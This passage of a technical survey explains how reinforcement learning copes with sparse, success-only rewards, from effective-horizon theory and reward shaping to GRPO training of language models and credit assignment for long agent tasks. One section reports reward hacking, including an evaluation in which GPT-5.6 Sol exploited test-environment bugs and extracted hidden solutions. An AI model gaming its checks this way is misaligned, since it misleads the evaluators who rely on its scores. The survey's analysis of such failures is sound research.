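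The effective horizon paper describes its predictions of how reward shaping changes training time as accurate, but the correlation between predicted and actual change was only 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The bound that ignores later rewards did worse for PPO, at 0.20, and much better for DQN, at 0.70. On a typical task, shaping changed training time by a factor of only 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN. The effective horizon's predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN, so predicting no change would usually have been closer.

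This test also counted only tasks that the algorithm solved both with and without shaping, so it excluded the most important cases, the tasks that the algorithm solved only with shaping.

Pretraining fits the theory more naturally, because GORP can finish its attempts with a pretrained policy in place of random play, which raises p. If p rises from one in a million to one in five in a 100-step task, the number of attempts per action falls from 5.3 million to 27. This is one possible explanation for why a robot model that already succeeds 20% of the time can improve so quickly. The pretrained policy can't find a route that it never tries, so it must still give every action some chance.

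Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from pretrained policies in 82 of the environments. They trained the Atari policies to imitate human players and the Procgen policies on other levels of the same games. They report that the effective horizon accurately predicted the change in training time. Three of the other bounds do not depend on the starting policy, and the one based on trying every action in every state gave very inaccurate predictions.

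### Where the theory falls short

The effective horizon treats each step as a separate problem, so it doesn't account for an agent reusing at one step what it learned at another. In a 30-step version of Pong, it predicts that learning will take about 5 billion steps. GORP took over 80 million, while PPO and DQN needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a network that learns to hit the ball once can hit it again in later rounds, while GORP has to learn each hit separately.

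A designer also can't calculate H for a new task without the full table of the environment, which is enough to compute the best policy directly. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining results than predicting them. It also covers only environments with a fixed list of actions, which excludes most robots.

The first version of the theory also required a deterministic environment, because GORP memorizes a list of actions and must return to exactly the same state many times. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) removed this requirement with an algorithm called SQIRL. Like GORP, SQIRL collects experience by playing at random after the steps it has already learned. But it trains a neural network to predict the return of random play from any state, whereas GORP averages many attempts from one state. When the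 task needs more lookahead, SQIRL refines these predictions with a few more rounds of training.

The researchers tested SQIRL on the BRIDGE tasks with sticky actions. PPO solved 96 of the 155 tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed. Its training times correlated at 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, compared with 0.48 between PPO and DQN. The researchers tuned SQIRL's two settings separately for every task, so its total of 69 overstates how well it would do on an unfamiliar one. The close match still supports their claim that PPO and DQN succeed for reasons similar to SQIRL's.

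Chance in the environment also removes the guarantee that an agent can learn from a success-only reward without lookahead. Suppose one door leads to a lottery that ends in success 30% of the time, and another leads to a corridor where the agent always succeeds if it makes five correct choices in a row, each from three options. Random play succeeds through the second door only once in 243 tries, so the lottery looks far better. A trained agent would take the corridor and succeed every time, but it would have to look five actions ahead to discover this.

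### Narrowing the search with a rough estimate

All of these results concern agents that explore at random. An agent that explores systematically doesn't need exponentially many samples, but in the worst case it has to visit every state, which is impractical in a large environment. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) shows how a designer's rough knowledge can shrink that search without changing the goal.

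Their starting point is an algorithm with count-based exploration bonuses. The designer then supplies a rough estimate Ṽ of the best possible value of each state. It may be too low, but only up to a known factor β:

V*(s) ≤ β × Ṽ(s) in every state s.

The algorithm scales the bonuses by the estimate Ṽ, so that the agent spends less time on states that look unpromising. It also caps the agent's own value for each state at β × Ṽ(s). The agent never receives Ṽ as a reward, and the bonuses fade with practice, so in the long run it still learns the best policy for the original reward.

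The cap lets the agent stop exploring whole regions. Suppose an attempt lasts 100 steps and the agent earns 1 for each step it spends at a goal 20 steps to the left of the start. Going straight there earns 80. An agent that first walks d steps to the right can earn at most 80 − 2d after turning back. If the cap is at most 1.5 times the true value, then 14 steps to the right the cap is at most 1.5 × 52 = 78. This is less than the 80 the agent could still earn by going left from the start, so it has no reason to explore further right, even if it has never seen the goal. The agent can rule out going further right after 4 steps if the cap is at most 1.1 times the true value, and after 27 steps if the cap is at most 3 times the true value.

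Gupta and colleagues prove that when an agent has a rough estimate of each state's value, the main part of the experience it needs depends on the number of states it can't rule out using the estimate, rather than the total number of states. In their simulations, the estimate helped much more in a maze with a long useless corridor behind the start than in a single corridor, which had few states to rule out. Using the estimate to cap the learned values helped more than using it to scale the exploration bonuses, and doing both generally worked best.

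### When the estimate is wrong

An estimate that is too generous only wastes time, because the agent explores places it could have skipped. In the simulations, a β of 1.2 or 1.5 made little difference, but very large values slowed learning, more so in corridors than in open grids, where the agent has many routes to the goal.

An estimate that is too low even after multiplying by β is more dangerous. If the cap on a state along the best route is below what the agent could really earn there, the agent may abandon that route permanently. The proof assumes this case does not occur. Unlike a badly chosen reward, which can make a wrong policy optimal, such an estimate leaves the goal correct but may cause the agent to stop looking for it.

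Designers rarely know β in advance. Gupta and colleagues had the algorithm try several values during training and favour those that led to higher returns. This worked about as well as knowing β when the estimate was moderately accurate. But with a success-only reward, the agent earns zero whatever the value of β until it first reaches the goal, so this method can't help with the first success.

The simulations also favor the method because Gupta and colleagues built each estimate by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors. A real designer's estimate is more likely to be wrong in a consistent direction, for example because it uses the straight-line distance to the exit and ignores a wall.

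### Correct rewards that teach at different speeds

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022), Sowerby, Zhou and Littman compared rewards that all make the same policy optimal. They generated about 10 million random rewards for a small grid world with a goal and a lava square. Only about 5,000 made the intended policy optimal, and Q-learning's learning speed varied widely among those.

"Designing Rewards for Fast Learning" (2022) proposes two measures to explain why agents learn faster from some rewards than from others. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. A large gap should make the best action easier to identify. The subjective discount is the lowest discount factor at which the reward still favours the intended policy. A low value means that the agent can choose well without looking far ahead. In a grid world, rewards with a low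 subjective discount usually led to faster learning.

They then tested several rewards on a chain of 60 states, where the agent starts at the left end and must reach the right end, with γ = 0.95. A reward of 1 at the goal gives an action gap of about 0.0024, while a penalty of 1 per step gives a gap of 0.0485. Q-learning learned much faster from the penalty, as Koenig and Simmons had predicted.

The gap probably doesn't explain this result. Multiplying the goal reward by 20 would widen its gaps to match the penalty's, but a table that starts at zero still wouldn't change before the first success. As in the boxes experiment, the penalty helps because it makes the starting values optimistic. The gap may matter more for neural networks, whose errors can hide small differences between actions.

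The results with denser rewards don't depend on this point. Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal at every third state of the chain and compared two ways of rewarding them:

- In one version, every subgoal gave −0.7, slightly better than the −1 for an ordinary step. The agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals at all.
- In the other, the rewards for subgoals rose toward the goal. The agent learned much faster.

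They also tested reward functions that gave every state its own reward. One, chosen because its action gap was nearly zero, taught the agent much more slowly than another designed for fast learning. Both were fully dense, so feedback at every step does not by itself make a reward easy to learn from.

In the reward designed for fast learning, every state before the goal had a negative reward, so the agent gained nothing by delaying. Sowerby and colleagues computed these rewards with a linear program, which finds the best values under a set of constraints. The program needs the intended policy and a full description of how the environment responds to each action. A designer who has both can already tell the agent what to do, so the method can illustrate a good dense reward but can't supply one for an unsolved task.

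## Language models trained on right-or-wrong answers, 2023–2026

In theory, a pretrained policy learns faster than a random one because it reaches the goal by chance more often. Large language models are the biggest practical example. Developers first pretrain them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of text, and many then train them further by reinforcement learning. The state is the question plus the text written so far, each action is the next token, and the attempt ends with an answer.

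A program checks the model's work by comparing a maths answer with the known one or running the model's code on a set of tests. The model earns 1 if the result passes and 0 otherwise, which researchers call a verifiable reward. Without pretraining, this reward would be useless, because a model that chose at random among 100,000 tokens would write a particular five-token answer about once in 10^25 attempts.

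### Why a right-or-wrong check could train DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version that skipped the usual training on example answers and was trained only by reinforcement learning. Its reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Once every response to a question follows the format, the format part adds the same amount to each response's reward, so it has no effect on a training method that compares those responses with one another.

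R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Much of the result can be explained by the starting success rate of 15.6%, at which a group of 16 responses contains at least one correct answer 93% of the time. The rate on the training questions may have been different. DeepSeek also attributes the result to the starting model, which had seen so much mathematics and code in pretraining that it could already write plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

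DeepSeek's early failures fit this account, though not perfectly. Models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on the AIME, and their responses became repetitive as they grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved a great deal. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning needs a large enough base model, but size can't be the only thing that matters. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek started from Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. After about 10,000 updates it scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version.

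DeepSeek acknowledges that its pretraining data included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have picked up some of its skill from them. But Qwen2-Math-7B also improved in that experiment, and it came out a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so it could not have learned from that model's answers.

Imitating a stronger model, where one exists, works better than training with a binary reward. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Another of the same size scored 72.6% after imitating solutions from a set of 800,000 samples written by DeepSeek-R1. Robots also learned faster from demonstrations, but imitation requires a demonstrator that can already do the task.

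### Comparing responses within a group

The learning method behind R1-Zero is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO trains a second network to predict how well the model should do, then reinforces whatever did better than predicted. GRPO drops the second network. It samples several responses to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

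The update makes every token of a response more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy.

Suppose 2 of 8 responses are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The table lists the advantages for other groups of eight.

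| Correct responses | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

GRPO gives a lone success the strongest push, so it makes good use of rare successes. If all eight responses fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, as with a batch of failures in the lock. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The only remaining term is the drift penalty, which can only pull the model back toward where it was.

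If the model solves a question once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 64 responses contains a success only 0.6% of the time. Getting one group with a success takes about 157 groups on average, or 10,000 full-length responses. *QuestA* (2025) proves a general version of this. If the model's chance of solving any of the questions is at most δ, and training draws about 1/δ samples, there is a constant probability that the model never changes. That probability is about 37% when the chance is exactly δ and training draws exactly 1/δ samples.

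*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares GRPO, the basic policy gradient and two other methods. Under all of them, a question with no correct response contributes no gradient. The paper's method, MaxRL, gives more weight to hard questions. In tests on mazes and on school arithmetic with a very small model, it left a smaller share of questions with a zero success rate than GRPO did. It helps the model learn more from the successes it already has, which may in time make more questions solvable.

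Some developers discard groups that provide no signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong response. The drawback, as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, is that the questions that would most extend the model's ability often provide no signal. In *InT* (2026), more than 80% of the groups contained no success at the start of training on a selected set of Olympiad-level problems.

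### When no response is correct

*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* reports that 1,000 steps with a binary reward raised success on mazes from 66.1% to 72.9%, but only from 2.4% to 2.5% on FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots without crossing lines. The researchers then replaced the binary reward with partial credit, which for FlowFree was a weighted sum of scores for keeping the dots in place, joining them, keeping each colour connected and filling the grid. Success rose to 7.9% on FlowFree and from 2.9% to 6.1% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. On mazes, partial credit gave 72.2%, no better than the binary reward.

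The binary reward on FlowFree was probably not zero everywhere. If the 2.4% success rate were spread evenly over the puzzles, about a third of the groups of 16 would contain a success. Either the successes came mostly from a few easy puzzles, or the model learned very little from isolated successes in a noisy process. Even with partial credit, the best model still failed on 92% of the FlowFree puzzles.

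In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They rewrote it as a programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining, and made up new puzzles. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved none of these in 128 tries per puzzle, and training it using GRPO with a reward for passing every test made no progress.

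The researchers then rewarded the model for the fraction of tests its program passed. This gave it something to learn from, but the reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1 program in 10,000 passing every test. Partial credit also misstates the task here, because a program that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which rejection is correct without solving the problem.

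Training succeeded when it used partial credit briefly and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then rose sharply, and the trained model ended with a pass rate of nearly 100%. The rarity of successes could explain the delay. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each, or 768 attempts, so a pass rate of 1 in 10,000 would give one success about every 13 steps, or about 35 over the whole plateau. The warm-up only had to make success possible, and the all-or-nothing reward could then teach the rest of the task and remove any habits that partial credit had encouraged.

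Sun and colleagues present this result as evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen what a model can already do. Sceptics had found that a base model given many tries often matches the trained model, which suggests that training only makes existing solutions more frequent. A rise in pass rate from 0 in 128 to nearly 100% is hard to explain that way, at least for this family. The result does not show that the model discovered the solution through the binary reward, because that reward alone had failed.

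The recipe failed on a harder family from the same game, where partial credit rose a little and then flattened while the full-pass rate stayed at zero. Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the plateau. Saving successful programs and adding them to later groups made the jump come earlier but slowed the final stage. Showing the model the tests it had failed and letting it continue made the jump come earlier still, but training became less stable. The model often kept its wrong program after seeing the failed test.

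### Easier problems and hints

Another approach keeps the reward and changes the questions, much as Co-Reyes and colleagues made their deer easier to catch. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and asked for the path from the centre to a given end point. With three branches of three nodes, the model succeeded about 20% of the time before training, and it learned the task with all four training methods they tried. With ten branches of ten nodes, it never succeeded before training, and all four methods failed.

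Two of the methods that failed were supposed to provide dense rewards. One of them, VinePPO, has the model finish the solution several times from before a step and several times from after it, and uses the change in success rate as the step's reward. If every completion fails, the change is zero at every step, so the dense reward gives the model no more to learn from than the sparse reward it is computed from.

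The other method uses a different model to finish the solutions. Prakash and Buvanesh supplied helper models that solved about 65% and 85% of the large graphs. The steps then received non-zero rewards 50% to 60% of the time, but the trained model's responses often collapsed into repeated characters. They suspect that the helpers' way of solving the problem was too different from the model's own. A designer with such a helper could also have the model imitate it, but they ruled this out to test reinforcement learning by itself.

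Plain GRPO-style training worked once the training data included graphs with five branches of five nodes. Both helpers were trained this way, the 65% model on only the medium graphs and the 85% model on an equal mix of medium and large ones.

Very easy graphs did not help. When the easy half of the mixture had two branches of five nodes, the model learned to look at two branches and then commit to an answer. When it had five branches of two nodes, the model learned to read the answer straight from the list. In both cases the average reward stayed at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. With an equal mix of all four sizes, the model solved everything, so a designer does not have to guess the right difficulty. Prakash and Buvanesh tested one small model on one kind of puzzle, and they say they don't know whether the result carries over to mathematics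 or programming.

Sun and colleagues also found that success depends on the kind of practice. They first trained their model on basic Manufactoria puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. When the intermediate puzzles involved matching patterns in the tape, the model went on to near-complete mastery of the target family, which is also about finding patterns. When the puzzles instead treated the tape as a number to compare with a threshold, the model's pass rate on the target family stayed low. Difficulty is easy to measure, but a designer has to know what skill the target task needs in order to pick the right practice for it.

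Hints are a third way to get a first success. *QuestA* adds part of the solution to the question. If a problem needs two insights and the model finds each of them once in 1,000 attempts, it solves the problem once in a million attempts. Given the first insight, it succeeds once in 1,000. Salimans and Chen's agent benefited in the same way from starting near the end of the recorded game. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds hints only to problems with a pass rate of 0%. The model writes the hints itself, so this step needs no human-written solutions.

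However, the model will face the real problem without the hint, and learning the second insight doesn't help if it still can't find the first. Salimans and Chen dealt with this by moving the starting point back to the beginning of the game, but a fixed hint does not change. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* raises this objection and proposes training a second model to write hints. This model is given the question, one of the solver's failed attempts and the reference solution, and it is trained to write hints that improve the solver's answers once the hint is removed.

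### Rewards for each step of a solution

GRPO credits all the tokens in a successful response equally, including those in any mistaken steps. A process reward scores the intermediate steps. Human labellers or a program mark steps as right or wrong, and a process reward model trained on these labels scores new steps. This is Newell's proposal for chess, with learned judgments in place of hand-written subgoals.

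The best-known case for training on individual steps is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which compared scoring models trained on step labels with scoring models trained on outcomes alone. Each model had to choose the best of 500 candidate solutions to competition mathematics problems. The one trained on steps chose better at every amount of training data. *TextualVerifier* (2025) gives the step-trained model's accuracy on the MATH test as 78.2%. Part of the advantage comes from solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, which an answer check marks as correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* cautions that the MATH data probably exaggerates this problem.

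Choosing among 500 finished solutions does little to exploit a scorer's flaws, because the model that writes them isn't being trained to raise its scores. In reinforcement learning, it is. DeepSeek tried process reward models and dropped them, partly because general reasoning has no obvious unit that counts as a step, automatic labels for the steps were not good enough, and human labels would not scale. Its main objection was that a learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it to keep up takes more computation. DeepSeek still found such models good for ranking finished answers, which agrees with the 2023 result. It lists the attempt among its failures but adds that others may yet succeed.

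DeepSeek had similar trouble with other learned rewards. It used a model of human preferences as the reward to make R1 more helpful in general conversation, but limited this to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage because more steps could lead to gaming of that reward.

*VeriGate* (2026) describes the same trade-off, reporting that process reward models improve credit assignment and speed up learning, but that a policy trained directly on their scores can exploit systematic errors in them without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the learned judge with programmed checks. The model builds its solution from components that each declare their inputs and outputs, and a program checks every step against these declarations. The checks need no step labels, and persuasive wording can't fool them. However, they can confirm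 that a step returned a list of numbers but not that the numbers are right, so they may miss the most important mistakes.

For agents that act in the world, it is often unclear whether a single action was right, so their process rewards are usually estimated from the final outcome. VinePPO's failure shows that these estimates cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones until some attempts succeed.

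### Passing the check without doing the task

DeepSeek attributes much of its success to reliable checks. It found that fixed rules were hard to game, as was a language model that compares a short answer with a reference answer. Both checks reward only the result, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) notes that a model can make a mistake in the middle of a solution and still finish with the correct answer.

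Lucky guesses matter most on the hardest problems. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right about once in 1,000 attempts. If a model solves a problem by reasoning only once in 10,000 attempts and guesses the rest of the time, correct guesses will outnumber real solutions by about ten to one, and training will mostly reinforce guessing.

This problem is larger in programming, because a model can pass tests in ways that their writers never intended. Suppose a model solves a task honestly once in 10,000 attempts and finds a loophole once in 50. More than 99% of its passing attempts use the loophole, and the rarer honest successes are, the more of the learning signal comes from gaming the tests. If one attempt in a group of 16 uses the loophole and the other 15 fail honestly, GRPO gives the loophole attempt an advantage of +3.87 and each honest failure −0.26.

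Recent studies report behaviour of this kind, and reasoning that could lead to it. *SCARCE* (2026) describes coding agents that looked for an existing answer to a software bug when they should have worked one out. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that, across successive versions of OpenAI's o3 line of models, reasoning about how the task would be graded became more common as reinforcement learning went on. This is not gaming in itself, since a model may reason about the grader and still do the task. In these tests, the o3 models rarely both recognised that they were being tested and openly chose against what the grader would reward. GPT-5.5 did so markedly more often, but only in one arrangement of the prompt.

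The clearest sign of how much the check matters is a June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) had just introduced Sol as the company's flagship. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's test suite has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

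METR (2026) reported that it detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* says that the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. The estimate of its ability then depended on how METR scored these attempts, as R&D World reports:

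| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (plausible range 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | more than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the wide range in the middle row. The largest figure is 24 times the smallest, although the model and its attempts are the same. The cheating rate includes only the cheating METR detected. METR could read Sol's raw reasoning, which may have made its cheating easier to detect than other models' cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication.

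This was a test of a finished model, so it doesn't show what taught Sol to cheat. But a training run that used the same tests without METR's scrutiny would have given a reward of 1 for each undetected cheat. That reward would still have been success-only but not faithful, because it would have ranked a model that cheated undetected on every task above one that honestly solved half of them.

Whether a reward is sparse therefore doesn't determine whether it is faithful, meaning that it rewards the right thing. Potential-based shaping can give a reward at every step and still rank policies as the designer would, while a single check at the end can rank them wrongly if an agent can pass it without doing the task.

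## Long tasks with one reward at the end, 2018–2026

An agent that shops on a website or repairs software may take 50 actions, reading the result of each before choosing the next, yet it gets only one score, just as a language model does for a single response to a maths question. The agent may succeed often enough to learn something, but the score doesn't show which actions it should repeat.

### How much evidence one decision needs

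Suppose an agent takes 100 steps in each attempt, with two options at every step, and succeeds half the time. Only one step affects the result. There, the better option leads to success 55% of the time and the worse one 45%. The agent tries both equally often, so after N attempts it has taken each option N/2 times. The difference between the two observed success rates varies by chance, with a standard error of

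√(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ (N/2) + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ (N/2)) = √(0.99/N).

The real difference is 0.10. It equals two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, when N is about 400.

After 400 attempts, the step that matters shows a difference of more than two standard errors only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed difference as to enlarge it. The other 99 steps have no effect, but each has a 4.6% chance of showing a difference that large in one direction or the other, so four or five of them will look as important as the real one. A threshold of 3.5 standard errors would exclude nearly all of them, but detecting the real step five times out of six would then take about 2,000 attempts.

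A policy gradient credits every action in a successful attempt instead of running this test. Of every 100 successes, 55 took the better option and 45 the worse one, so successes push this choice the right way 55 times and the wrong way 45 times. The pushes on the other 99 steps are noise. GRPO, the group-comparison method used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, often uses groups of eight attempts, which gives the estimated difference a standard error of 35 percentage points, three and a half times the real difference.

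The agent would learn much faster if it were told, right after the decisive step, that its chance of success had risen from 50% to 55%.

### Moving the reward to where the prediction changes

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) explains why delayed rewards hurt the two standard ways of estimating an action's value. The first averages the full returns that followed the action, which mixes its effect with the effects of everything that happened later. The paper proves that the number of states a delayed reward affects can grow exponentially with the length of the delay. The second, used in Q-learning, passes value back one step at a time, and the paper proves that the number of updates this needs can also grow exponentially with the delay.

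RUDDER gives the example of a shop that repairs and sells watches and wants to know whether repairing a certain brand is profitable. The shop knows the sale price and learns the repair cost immediately, but learns the delivery cost only later. If it already knows the average delivery cost, it can add this to each repair cost and judge from the repairs alone. RUDDER aims to do the same for an agent by making the expected future reward zero, so that the agent can judge an action from its immediate reward.

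It trains a network to predict the final return from the steps of an attempt. The reward at the end disappears, and the agent instead receives at each step

new reward = predicted return after this step − predicted return before it.

In the 100-step example, an ideal predictor estimates a 0.50 chance of success until the decisive step, when its estimate moves to 0.55 or 0.45. The agent's reward at that step is the change, +0.05 or −0.05. The rest of the outcome depends on luck, and the rewards from luck average zero. A learner that compares actions by expected immediate reward now finds a difference of 0.10 at the decisive step and none at the other 99.

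Redistributing the reward leaves each attempt's total unchanged, so every policy keeps the same expected return, and a reward that stated the task correctly still does. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that this holds even when the redistribution is poor. A bad predictor slows learning but doesn't change which policies are best. Their setting has no discounting, since moving a discounted reward to an earlier step would change its value.

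In the RUDDER paper, Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that learning with potential-based shaping can still be exponentially slow because it keeps the original reward at the end and adds to it. This is true of an arbitrary potential. But if the potential is the agent's own chance of success from each state, shaping is nearly equivalent to RUDDER, because the shaping reward on the last step cancels most of the final reward. RUDDER's main addition is a way to learn such a potential from finished attempts.

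In many tasks, the last state contains everything that determines the reward, as when a box stands on its target. A network can then predict the return perfectly from that state without using the earlier steps, so the whole reward stays at the end. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the "explaining away" problem.

"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" reports that, on artificial tasks with delayed rewards, its method learned much faster than averaging full returns and exponentially faster than temporal-difference methods and reward shaping. Adding RUDDER to PPO also improved scores on Atari games, most clearly in those where the reward comes late. The artificial tasks suit the method, so the Atari gains are better evidence of how well it works on other tasks.

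The guarantee covers how the reward ranks policies, but Arjona-Medina and colleagues say it is hard to prove that training reaches an optimal one. An agent that learns only from immediate rewards could also favor a step that the predictor overrates, since the correction comes later in the attempt. The predictor needs successes, because if every attempt returns 0, it learns to predict 0 everywhere and there is no reward to move. It is still subject to the statistical problem described above, so after 400 attempts it can mistake the same four or five irrelevant steps for important ones, unless the important pattern appears at many steps and the predictor can pool the evidence from them.

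Later methods, which *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) reviews, mostly simplified the prediction. One trains a network to give each step a reward, with the sum as close as possible to the attempt's return. These rewards reflect the return only as well as their sum matches it, and the agent could exploit any error. Another method divides the return equally among all the steps, so each step of a successful 100-step attempt gets 0.01. This is close to what GRPO does with language models.

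### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Most recent work on language-model agents uses two text-based benchmarks, ALFWorld and WebShop. ALFWorld sets household tasks, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere, with a limit of 50 steps. WebShop asks the agent to find and buy a product that fits a description, usually within 15 steps. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with plain GRPO succeeds on 72.8% of ALFWorld tasks and 56.8% of WebShop tasks, and a 7-billion-parameter model succeeds on 77.6% and 66.1%. These agents already earn the reward often, so better credit assignment is a plausible way to improve them.

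GRPO compares whole attempts. GiGPO (Feng et al., 2025) also finds steps in different attempts where the agent saw the same thing, and compares what followed. Suppose four of eight attempts reach the same kitchen, open different cupboards first, and succeed equally quickly. GRPO reinforces each choice of cupboard, but GiGPO's step-level comparison scores each one zero because the choice made no difference.

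GiGPO discounts the outcomes it compares, so it also favours faster successes. With γ = 0.95, a success 5 steps later counts for 0.77 and one 20 steps later for 0.36. Otherwise, the credit comes entirely from the success-only reward. GiGPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model to 90.8% success on ALFWorld and 75.2% on WebShop.

The comparison is impossible when only one attempt reached a state. It can also mislead, because two agents may see the same room when only one of them holds the object. A group of four attempts is far too small to detect anything but a large effect, so the step-level credit is finer-grained than GRPO's but also noisier.

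*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes GACA, which varies the mix of the two signals from step to step. GACA gives more weight to step-level credit where the model's response was surprising, meaning that the model had given it a low probability. The idea is that low-probability responses tend to occur where the model is choosing between different actions, so that is where a finer comparison is worth its noise. The weight is

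step-level weight = 0.5 + 0.25 × (surprise ÷ average surprise in the attempt), up to 1.

Suppose an attempt failed, with an attempt-level advantage of −0.5, but one of its steps did better than others taken from the same state, with a step-level advantage of +1.5. If the step was as surprising as the average step, the step-level advantage gets a weight of 0.75, and the combined advantage is 0.25 × (−0.5) + 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.0. If it was twice as surprising, the weight is 1 and the combined advantage is 1.5.

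GACA reached 96.9% on ALFWorld and 81.0% on WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 98.2% and 83.6% with the 7-billion-parameter one. In ablation tests on ALFWorld with the smaller model, either signal alone gave about 85%, a fixed half-and-half mix gave 93.1%, and shuffling the surprise scores among the steps of each attempt gave 88.5%. Mixing the signals clearly helps. The further gain of about four points from adapting the mix is less certain, because the reported result for each model size comes from a single training run.

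GACA uses surprise only to decide which of two outcome-based signals counts for more, so it mostly redistributes the original reward. It adds only a penalty of 0.1 for commands that the environment can't carry out.

### Judging steps in hindsight

Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, asks how much more likely an action becomes once the outcome is known:

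ratio = P(action, given the state and success) ÷ P(action, given the state).

Suppose eight attempts start in the same kitchen. Four open the fridge first and three of them succeed, and four open a drawer first and one succeeds. The agent opened the fridge first in half of all attempts but in three of the four successful ones, so the ratio for the fridge is 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5. The ratio for the drawer is 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the action deserves extra credit.

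A language model can write too many different actions to count them this way. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the model estimate the ratio's numerator instead. Their method, HCAPO, puts the successful final state into the prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action it took. The denominator is the average of these probabilities over the attempt. HCAPO clips the ratio, multiplies it by the discounted outcome, compares the result across the group, and adds it to GRPO's advantage.

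With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, HCAPO reached success rates of 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. A version of HCAPO that spreads credit over neighbouring steps reached 96.9% on ALFWorld.

HCAPO introduces a new proxy, the model's judgement of its own actions, and makes it less reliable by dividing by an average over the attempt. Suppose an action is so obvious that the model gives it a probability of 0.9 whether or not it knows the outcome. Its true ratio is 1, so it deserves no extra credit. But if the average over the attempt is 0.6, HCAPO gives it a ratio of 1.5. The method therefore tends to credit predictable actions as well as important ones, and an agent could in principle raise its credit by writing more predictable commands. The harm is limited because the hindsight score is multiplied by the outcome. In a failed attempt,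 the score is zero at every step, so it can't reward failure, but it also can't identify the good steps.

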